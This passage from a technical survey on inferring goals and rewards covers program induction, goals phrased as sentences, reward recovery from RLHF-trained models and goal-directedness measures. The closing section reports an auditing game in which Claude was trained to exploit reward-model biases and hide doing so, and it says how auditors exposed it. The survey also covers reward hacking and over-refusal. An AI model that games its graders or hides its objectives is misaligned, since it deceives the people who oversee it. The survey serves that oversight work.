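Python has no such limit in principle, since it can express any reward that a computer can calculate. In practice, the reward can depend only on what the state records, and it is limited to the programs the language model generates. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat". A neural network can learn to recognise a cat in a picture, but hardly anyone could write rules for doing so by hand. They suggest letting the code call an image recogniser, which would help in this case but make part of the reward unreadable again.

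A language model also tends to write the kinds of reward that programmers usually write, such as a distance to a target, a checklist of conditions, or a bonus for finishing. These suit tasks with a clear end, but might not suit an agent that wants to keep its options open or avoid attention. Running the model many times may not help, because its proposals tend to resemble one another.

### Predicting behaviour without a goal

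An observer who doesn't know where a pedestrian is going can still predict that the pedestrian will wait for the green light and then cross. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method built around such routines. Its programs describe what an agent does in each situation and don't have to include a goal.

ROTE shows a language model a record of an agent's moves and asks for short Python programs that would have produced them. In the main tests it collects 30 programs. Each program predicts a single action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error, and divides ε equally among the other actions. It then weights the programs using Bayes' rule and combines their predictions of the next action in proportion to those weights. It discards programs that predict almost nothing correctly and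 replaces them with new ones.

A program's prior is the probability that the language model would write it, found by multiplying the probabilities of its word pieces, so shorter programs are favoured. If each word piece has a probability of 0.9, a program with a hundred extra pieces has a prior about 38,000 times lower. Unlike the filter in Block Words, ROTE also counts the model's probabilities twice, because programs the model is more likely to write are generated more often and then given more weight.

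Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world called Construction, where agents patrol or move coloured blocks, and in Partnr, a simulated home where a robot controlled by a language model does chores. They compared it with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with AutoToM, which has a language model propose goals and beliefs and then tests them by inverse planning. The table shows the share of actions each method predicted correctly, using whichever of three language models worked best for that method. In Construction the methods had to predict several moves ahead, while in Partnr they had to predict only the next tool the robot would use.

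| Behaviour | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in Construction | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
| People in Construction | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Robot in Partnr | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The last column follows from the number of possible actions, which is 6 in Construction and 19 in Partnr. AutoToM did no better than guessing in two of the three tests, and with the other two language models it scored 0% on every test. Scores below chance probably mean that the method failed to produce usable answers, so this comparison is only weak evidence that goals are useless for prediction.

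Human predictions are a better test. In another experiment, 25 people watched a recording and predicted the next five moves. On average, ROTE predicted human behaviour about as well as they did, although they had also seen three earlier recordings of the same agent. The results varied by task. ROTE did better on repetitive routines, such as moving up when possible and otherwise down, while people did much better when the agent had an aim, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. People were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol, so goals don't fully explain the difference.

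### When a goal improves prediction

Suppose an agent has walked right along an empty corridor to a green block several times. The program "move right until you reach the block" and the goal "get to the green block" predict the same moves. If someone builds a wall across the corridor, the program predicts that the agent will keep pushing against the wall, while the goal, combined with a planner, predicts a detour. Their predictions would also differ if someone moved the block to the agent's left. So a goal improves prediction when the agent has to reach the same end in a new way.

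A goal adds little to the description of an agent on patrol. A reward that explained every step would have to reward following the route, much like the reward for Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that wants only to do what its policy prescribes. The program that describes the patrol is simpler, and it also works in a room of a different size.

A program can also contain a goal. Three of the ten scripted agents in Construction use A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. One of them searches for the shortest path to a green block, picks the block up and carries it towards a corner. A program that reproduced this agent's code would name the target and plan a path to it, so a reader could identify the goal. But ROTE's instructions are to write short, fast code with fixed rules for moving between a few internal states, which makes programs with a planner less likely.

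ROTE's results in new surroundings fit this account. After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps, it predicted the agent's next 10 moves in a different layout. Without writing new programs, it predicted more accurately than every alternative, but less accurately than it had in the original layout. In Partnr, where the robot has chores to finish and can't see the whole home, requiring the programs to follow a strict set of internal states lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 44.0% with the same language model. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better.

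The language models in these tests had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, and stronger ones may write programs that handle goals better. But even a helper that could perfectly predict an agent's moves would also need to know the agent's goal. A robot that predicts someone will walk to the cupboard can get out of the way, but if the cupboard is empty, it needs to know the person wanted a glass in order to bring one from another room.

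## Goals written as sentences by a language model

A language model can also write a goal as an ordinary sentence, such as "the user wants a nostalgic dinner". Another part of the method must then predict what a person with that goal would do or say. Of two systems developed largely at MIT, ALGAE turns each sentence into code and fits it to demonstrations, while GOOD has language models judge how well the sentences fit a conversation.

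### Asking which feature is missing

The robot arm that Bobu and colleagues built could detect that its features didn't explain a push, but it couldn't name the missing feature. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to name missing features. Its method, ALGAE, keeps the usual reward, a weighted sum of features, and has the language model add new features to it.

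Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table, and its only feature is the distance to the destination. A person demonstrates the task by taking the cup around a laptop. One cycle then goes as follows:

1. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a weight to the one feature, and the program computes the best path under that reward. The path runs straight over the laptop.
2. The language model receives both paths as lists of positions, marked correct and incorrect, along with a description of the task and the features already known. Asked for one new feature that explains the difference, it answers "horizontal distance to the laptop".
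3. A second prompt asks for code that calculates this distance.
4. The program adds the feature and fits all the weights again. The best path now curves around the laptop.
5. The program compares the new path with the demonstration. If they are close enough, it stops. Otherwise it starts another cycle, with the new path as the incorrect one.

Peng and colleagues show the model a path rather than a set of weights because the model can interpret a path more easily. They add one feature at a time because a reward with many irrelevant features can fit a few demonstrations and then fail in a new scene.

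The researchers tested ALGAE in small grid worlds and on a simulated arm. The table shows how well the resulting paths did after the researchers moved the relevant object, from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In the two comparisons that use only prompting, the model never saw the paths.

| Hidden preference | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model writes features and weights | Learning from raw positions |
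|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Keep the cup near the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Keep the cup upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Keep the cup away from the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

ALGAE had a large advantage for the laptop but none for the person. Learning from raw positions did about as well as picking a path at random. ALGAE's lead over prompting grew on a real four-legged robot with an arm, because the room was cluttered and the prompted model included the robot's position relative to every object.

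The prompts made the task easier. For the arm, the scene description named the person, the laptop and the tabletop, which were the subjects of three of the four preferences, and warned that the cup might slip. The stopping rule also compared paths using the true features, which would be unknown in a real case. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the path instead. They also acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants. If someone steered around the laptop out of habit, for example, the model would probably still infer a preference about the laptop.

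### A set of goals that changes during a conversation

Shoppers can add to and change their goals during a conversation. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) models this by extending the assistance game, in which a helper tries to achieve a goal that only the person being helped knows. Normally a designer fixes the possible goals in advance. In the open-universe version, the state of the game is a pair, (s, {g₁, g₂, …}), where s is the state of the world and {g₁, g₂, …} is the set of goals, of any size, that the person has at that moment. The reward is the number of those goals that s satisfies.

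For example, a person may start with the goal "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12" and then add "don't buy dairy". The items stop being goals once they are in the cart.

Their method for such games is GOOD, short for "GOals from Open-ended Dialogue". Each hypothesis is a set of goals, such as a vanilla cake for 12 with no dairy. After some conversation, a language model reads the transcript and the current sets and proposes a few more. GOOD uses another prompt to find sets that are now irrelevant, unreasonable, unsafe or repetitive, and removes them. It then ranks the remaining sets, and an action module either acts on the likely ones or asks the user another question.

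The simplest way to rank the sets is to ask the model which is most likely. The alternative is to sample 30% of the possible pairs of sets and ask the model which set in each pair better represents what the person wants. If the model picks one, that set gets 2 wins and the other gets 2 losses. If it answers that both are likely, each gets 1 win, and if it answers that both are unlikely, each gets 1 loss.

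GOOD summarises these results with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe an unknown success rate after some successes and failures. Its two parameters are α = wins + 1 and β = losses + 1, and

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))

Here is how the estimate for one set might change over four comparisons.

| Latest result | α | β | Mean win rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
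| None yet | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.083 |
| Clear win | 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.038 |
| Clear win | 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.020 |
| Both likely | 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.015 |
| Clear loss | 6 | 3 | 67% | 0.022 |

GOOD acts on a set when its mean is at least 85% and its variance is below 0.02. The set in the table qualifies after three comparisons, fails after the fourth, and would need six more clear wins to qualify again. The variance limit has no effect at these settings, because any set with a mean of 85% or more has a variance below 0.016.

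A high win rate doesn't mean the set is probably right. Two similar sets can both exceed 85%, and a set can do well because the sets it is compared with are poor. The "both unlikely" answer gives some protection against the tea-and-coffee error, since every listed goal can then lose. But the formula treats each comparison as separate evidence, although the same model makes all of them from the same transcript. If the model misunderstands a remark, it can repeat the mistake in every comparison, making a wrong answer look certain.

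### A person with no particular goal

*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu et al., 2025) describes an earlier version of the method that stays closer to Bayes' rule. This version tells a language model to role-play a person who wants, say, cocoa, and calculates how likely that person would be to say what the user said. It then does the same for every other goal on the list. The paper uses Llama 3, an open model, because the calculation needs the model's full output probabilities.

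The program also includes an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model role-plays a person with no given goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", those words fit this person better than someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the program requests new goals. The Unspecified Goal serves as a baseline, like the randomly moving agent in the kitchen example.

In a test on multiple-choice questions, each with five answers worded four ways, the method picked a version of the right answer 94.4% of the time. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered this to 93.2%. The right answer was always on the list, so the test doesn't show how reliably the method detects a missing goal.

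### Shopping baskets and household chores

For the 2025 tests of GOOD, Ma and colleagues wrote ten profiles of shoppers and four of people who wanted help from a simulated household robot. One shopper, Zoe, is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. GPT-4o-mini played the users and was told not to reveal their preferences too quickly. The baseline received the full conversation and chose actions without writing down any goals. A language model then scored the shopping basket or the robot's actions against the user's profile.

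| Method | Shopping, GPT-4.1-mini | Shopping, o4-mini | Robot, GPT-4.1-mini | Robot, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goals | 75.5% | 78.3% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| GOOD, ranking by pairs | 80.4% | 82.7% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| GOOD, asking for the likeliest set | 84.1% | 78.3% | 54.0% | 66.8% |

The gain was largest in the robot tasks, where the baseline often got stuck repeating questions or useless actions. Human raters, who saw some of the GPT-4.1-mini results, also preferred GOOD. In the robot tasks, they gave the baseline 44%, GOOD with pairwise ranking 63%, and GOOD with the simpler prompt 62%. The model's scores for the same runs were 29%, 76% and 48%, so the two ways of ranking differed by 28 points in the model's scores but by only one point in the human ratings. Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and model scores in the two domains,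 but each correlation is calculated from just three averages.

GOOD with pairwise ranking took 14 minutes per robot task with GPT-4.1-mini, while the baseline took 4, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Giving the baseline the same amount of time would make the comparison fairer. People did not rate the earlier version significantly higher than a baseline without explicit goals, in either shopping or robot tasks.

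GOOD infers goals only from what the user says. Ghose and colleagues compared it with their cooking assistant, which also uses the user's actions, and found that their assistant made significantly fewer mistakes.

### Weighing the evidence once the goals are listed

GOOD depends on a language model's judgement of how well each goal fits the evidence. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement separately by giving models a complete list of candidates. The problems came from four standard planning domains, including stacking lettered blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules, the starting state, the possible goals and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. It had to score every goal and name the one with the highest score, or all of them if several tied. An answer counted as accurate if it included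 the true goal.

The baseline was a conventional program based on landmarks, the actions that every route to a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks observed so far, so a goal with three out of four gets 0.75.

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
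| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

The top row overstates the performance of the three GPT models, because they returned four or five goals per problem and the landmark program returned 1.3. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a right answer by the number of goals returned. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS had a precision of 28%, compared with 39% for the landmark program. With all the actions, GPT-OSS reached 94% and the landmark program 89%.

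As the evidence grew, GPT-4o cut the number of goals it named from 4.1 to 1.8 without losing accuracy, so its precision doubled from 16% to 32%. An observer who ignored the actions and named fewer goals would have been right less often. Gusmão and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh when they conclude from GPT-4o's flat accuracy that it relied on prior knowledge of which goals are plausible and failed to use the growing evidence.

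The models' explanations show several kinds of error. GPT-4o gave every goal the same score on the grounds that none mentioned a certain block, although several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 was given every action in one problem but still worked out the wrong final tower of ten blocks. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a half-finished arrangement for the finished one, and Qwen often returned an empty answer.

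Some of these failures may come from the test itself. The models weren't told that the record of actions could have gaps, and Qwen rejected some sequences as impossible. The models were also instructed to give their scores before their explanation. GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200, which suggests that GPT-5.4 did little reasoning before giving its scores.

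A lack of planning ability is an unlikely cause. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. It also reports that GPT-5 performed about as well as the conventional planners.

Training can make language models better at weighing evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights, see which one the user preferred, and try again for five rounds. They measured how often each model made the same choice as an ideal Bayesian observer. Without this training, a Gemma 2 model did so about a third of the time, as expected by chance. A version trained on users' true choices reached 69%, and a version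 trained on the ideal observer's recommendations reached 84%. Those recommendations are sometimes wrong about the user, but they show what the evidence supports in each round. In a related approach, *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output goal hypotheses and their probabilities directly.

Prompting alone may not be enough to make a language model update its judgments reliably. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models intensive-care patients' records and an earlier risk estimate. When the earlier estimate changed a model's answer, it made the answer worse more often than better, and prompting did not make the updating reliable.

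Goals that change, as in an open-universe game, are also harder to infer. In *When Context Changes* (2026), accuracy on a user's current preference fell from 47.1% to 31.7% as the number of outdated values in the conversation rose from one to six. In *HorizonBench* (2026), all 25 models tested did worse on preferences that had changed, though only by 2.7 percentage points on average. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were random. GOOD's removal step could help by deleting old goals, if the model can identify them.

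### One idea of a normal user

In GOOD, a language model proposes the goals, judges how well they fit the user's words, and removes those that seem unreasonable. The earlier version makes the judging step explicit by having the model simulate how a person with each goal would speak. The model's idea of a normal user therefore counts against unusual goals at all three steps.

One test profile is a shopper who chooses food by tarot readings and symbolic meaning. Suppose this shopper asks for "something red for tonight". The model may propose tomato pasta rather than a meal that matches the cards. Even if it proposes the right goal, it may count the request against that goal because the shopper didn't mention tarot. The removal prompt may then lead the model to discard the goal as unreasonable. If the goal has an even chance of surviving each step, it has a one in eight chance of surviving all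 three.

Block Words had a more independent check, because its planner didn't use letter frequencies. ALGAE also has some protection, because a plausible but wrong feature usually won't reproduce the demonstrated path. GOOD has no comparable check outside the language model, although the user's next answer may contradict a wrong guess.

The experiments could easily miss this problem, because a language model also played the users. Most of the user profiles included the instruction to "behave like a normal human". In the 2025 tests, the models that played the users, ranked the goals and scored the results all came from OpenAI, so they may have had similar biases and missed the same goals. A harder test would use real people with unusual wishes.

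Users can read and correct goals written as sentences, which few shoppers could do with a Python program. The tarot shopper could add the missing goal in one line, even if the model would never have proposed it, but the program would have to keep its removal step from deleting that line. Ma and colleagues left such corrections to future studies, so it is not yet clear how often users would make them. A user also has to notice that a goal is missing, which is harder than spotting one that is wrong.

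## Recovering the reward behind a language model's answers

Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to look for the reward behind a language model's answers. Developers train most chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier version. Outsiders rarely see the reward model, and even its developers can't easily tell what it rewards.

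An observer who can collect answers from before and after this training can treat the later answers as expert behaviour and the earlier ones as the contrast. In the ideal case, the two versions are related by

P_after(y|x) = P_before(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. λ sets how strongly the training penalises change, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

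r(x,y) = λ·log(P_after(y|x) / P_before(y|x)) + λ·log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. If training makes a polite answer four times as probable and an insult half as probable, the polite answer's reward is higher by λ·log 8, or about 2.1λ. The formula recovers only what training changed, so it can't reveal a goal that the model pursues equally before and after training.

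### A first attempt with toxic comments

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) tried to recover the reward behind the answers of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the true reward, so they could check the recovered reward against it. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the base model's hidden state, its internal activity as it reads a text. They chose the weights by a maximum-margin fit, which aims to score non-toxic answers from the trained model well above toxic answers from the original. If x is the non-toxic answer's score minus the toxic answer's, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so pairs scored in the wrong order count double.

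The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The researchers then used these rewards to train new models. The table shows the probability of a toxic continuation.

| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

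RLHF hardly changed the larger model, yet the reward recovered from it was the better classifier. The accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how well the hidden states separate toxic from harmless text. The researchers had also sorted the training pairs by toxicity, so they had already chosen the difference the method was supposed to find.

Sixty rounds of fitting produced sixty reward functions. Eight performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Part of this ambiguity is unimportant, because adding a constant to every reward can turn one kind of function into the other. Joselowitz and colleagues considered the variety useful because a developer could pick the version that suits the task, but an auditor needs to know which one the target model learned.

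### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. The reward is again a weighted sum, θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is the average hidden state for answer y. The prior for each weight is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero and equally wide for every feature. The likelihood is a logistic function of the difference Δφ between the features of the trained model's answer and those of the baseline's:

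P(trained model's answer is preferred | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ·Δφ))

With the constant α at 1, a reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the updated distribution over the weights. A wide posterior means that many different rewards fit the answers, and more evidence should narrow it.

The program approximates the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight. It measures the posterior's total width by the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the log variances. Bou and colleagues supplied the evidence in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the log-determinant was −897 after five rounds and −196 for a single-round fit. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 75.2% and 76.0% respectively.

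The narrowing is less impressive than it looks, because when spread over the 2,048 numbers in that model's hidden state, it makes each weight's standard deviation only about 16% smaller. Exact Bayesian updating would also give the same posterior whether the evidence came in one batch or five, so if both fits used the same pairs, the difference between them comes from the approximation.

Separate bell curves can also hide ambiguity. Suppose insults and swear words always occur together. The evidence then determines only the sum of their weights, and the difference stays as uncertain as it was at the start. But separate curves can't represent this link between the weights, so both curves narrow as evidence accumulates, and the program reports near-certainty about each weight.

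Training models on the recovered rewards gives better support for using more evidence. A model trained on the average reward from the first round produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contained no insults but made no sense. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. With rewards from later rounds, the answers were coherent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

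Bou and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty about the reward could help detect outputs from altered prompts. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and found that the variance of the reward ranked an output from an altered prompt above one from an unaltered prompt 86–88% of the time, compared with 55–58% for a toxicity classifier. But the variance is Σ σᵢ²φᵢ(y)², where σᵢ is the uncertainty of each weight and φᵢ(y) is the corresponding feature of the text, so it rises for any text with extreme features. It can flag unusual text but could miss a mistaken reward for ordinary text.

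### From a reward to readable features

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that learns its own features. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and has to identify the trained model's answer. It assigns each answer a reward r and gives answer i the probability exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rⱼ). If the trained model's answer gets a reward of 2 and the others get 0, its probability is 65%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is the trained model's is proportional to P_after/P_before, so the network learns the same ratio as in the formula above. Z(x) cancels because all five answers share a prompt. The observer needs only samples of answers, not their probabilities.

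The researchers tested the method on targets trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the targets, where 50% would mean a judge had no preference.

They used a sparse autoencoder to make the reward readable. This network rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The reward's last layer is linear, so the score becomes a sum of one contribution per active feature. The program then compares each feature's average contribution on known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution. It flags features that raise the reward and whose average contribution on those examples is more than two standard deviations above normal.

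The program flagged 22 features for a target that had learned to write long answers. GPT-4o described these features from the passages that activated them most. They fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding. The program flagged 19 features for a target that refused too many requests, including refusal phrases and hedging. Penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly.

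This partly solves the naming problem, although the names depend on another language model's reading of the passages. The method gets its features from the data, but it also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that someone must therefore already know what the hacking looks like.

### Features borrowed from a relative

The two methods that use a weighted sum allow any weights but fix the features. If two answers have the same features, as with the kettle and the toaster, no weights can give them different rewards, so such pairs leave the posterior unchanged. The posterior's width measures only uncertainty about the weights, not about which features are missing. The network in IR³ learns its own features, but only ones that help distinguish answers to the chosen prompts.

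Joselowitz et al. and Bou et al. both took the features from the target's own model or its base model. Such a closely related model probably represents many of the distinctions the target acts on, which is an advantage. But it may represent other distinctions weakly, and its biases can carry over into the inferred reward.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma for value biases. The models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical human preferences. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed substantially only with about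 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that much training.

In this experiment, training added small adjustable matrices to each frozen model, and these could change the model's internal features. The two weighted-sum methods kept the features fixed, so the size of the bias may differ. But a prior that treats all features equally isn't neutral either. Suppose politeness and honesty explain the same answers equally well, but a change in politeness shifts the features by ten units and a change in honesty shifts them by one. To create a reward gap of 1, politeness needs a weight of 0.1 and honesty a weight of 1. A prior centred on zero favours the smaller weight, and therefore politeness. If the target's family represents honesty weakly, the audit will tend to underestimate honesty's role. Fitting the reward again with features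 from an unrelated model would show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

### Is there a goal to recover?

Christian and colleagues also point out that the formula relating two versions of a model works for almost any two models. They computed the reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, although nobody had trained one into the other. For the same question, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" nearly the lowest. So a reward can explain the difference between two models even if neither model pursued it.

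MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a proposed utility function, another name for a reward function, predicts behaviour. For a single decision among n options, their measure is

average log P(action | utility function) − log(1/n)

The first term uses the Boltzmann formula with whichever β predicts the actions best, and the second subtracts what random guessing would achieve. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

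If the utility function is unknown, the program searches a set of functions for the one with the highest score. In one grid world, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching any of several squares, and it always went to the nearest ones. A utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted the agent's moves better than the true function did. A search for the best fit can therefore return a goal that is too narrow.

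The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function may reward. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model against its own output text would reveal little. The methods for recovering rewards do score output text, and they avoid a similarly uninformative explanation only because their features and training data are limited.

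In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In a grid without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If every path ends in a black hole, a mouse that wants to reach it looks the same as one that doesn't care. Behaviour may also not show whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. With two mice, each one's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, which quickly makes the calculation unmanageable.

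They doubt that looking inside an agent solves the problem, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against studying activity inside a running model, because the classifier was given only weights. The grid without cheese is easier to address, since MacDermott and colleagues already treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the agent lacks one, and an observer can add cheese. It is harder to determine how specific a goal is, because each new test rules out only some of the alternatives.

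Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools, so the dispute is largely about what a good score means. The same dispute arises over beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### Comparing actions with internal states

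An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate what a model can do, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities towards a given goal. Most of the models tested did not use their abilities fully.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistaken beliefs instead. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square, and trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps identified about 70–75% of squares correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on these maps, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid. Those mistakes may have come from an inaccurate internal map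 rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of the matches would occur by chance, since two of the four possible moves in an open grid are often optimal. The real grid also predicted the moves slightly better than the maps did, at about 87%.

A useless key also influenced the model, which picked it up in 17% of runs and made 75% of its non-optimal moves towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. When they edited the model's internal activity directly, its actions changed only if they edited all layers at once, so it remains unclear whether the decoded maps guide its moves.

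Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found stronger causal evidence in a coding model. They gave it prompts that listed two to four steps for a program. They could read the next step from the activity of 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they copied this activity into the model as it processed a program in another language, it carried out the same step there in up to 96% of cases. They propose that the model repeatedly works out its current goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward. They also report informative readouts from a misaligned model, but these causal tests used goals stated in the prompt.

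A utility function that predicts a model's choices well may not capture what motivates its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups. The utilities predicted 94.4% of choices held back for testing. The researchers then told the models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Texts written for a preferred outcome beat those written for a less preferred one only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could detect extra effort. Auditors therefore need to test a reward recovered from one kind of answer on other kinds of behaviour before treating it as the model's goal.

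## Audits of language models with planted goals

Nobody knows the true goals of an ordinary language model, so researchers who recover a reward from one have little to check it against. In an auditing game, the answer is known because one team trains a hidden goal or behaviour into a model. That team may also train the model to deny that it is hiding anything. Auditors who don't know what was trained in then investigate the model and try to name it. Like the observer in Block Words, they have no list of candidates, but they can choose what evidence to collect by deciding what to ask.

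### A model that plays to its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these games and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude to produce whatever reward models score highly, including things that people don't want. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training, which they later copied in an openly available model:

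1. The model learned to predict the text of invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. The researchers trained it to act on these biases, with example answers and then with reinforcement learning.
3. They trained it to hide what it was doing.

According to the documents, reward models also give very low scores to answers that attribute a model's odd behaviour to flaws in its training, so hiding the goal was one way for the model to pursue it.

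The researchers left five of the biases out of step 2, so the model had learned about them only from the documents. Acting on those five would make sense for a model whose goal was high scores, but not for one with a set of separate habits. The open copy, built on Llama 3.3 70B, acted on them more often after step 2. This is fairly good evidence of a single goal, though the model may just have been behaving the way the documents described AI models behaving.

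### How the human teams searched

Four teams of researchers investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025), three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed despite extensive efforts.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's internal activity into features. One kind of prompt made the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer. The model had been trained in concealment only on the assistant's side of the conversation, and Marks told VentureBeat that the user messages it wrote sometimes gave the secret away. About 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases, compared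 with 11.4% of samples in which the model completed a third-person account of an assistant behaving strangely. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both rates fell to nearly zero in the open copy after the concealment training.

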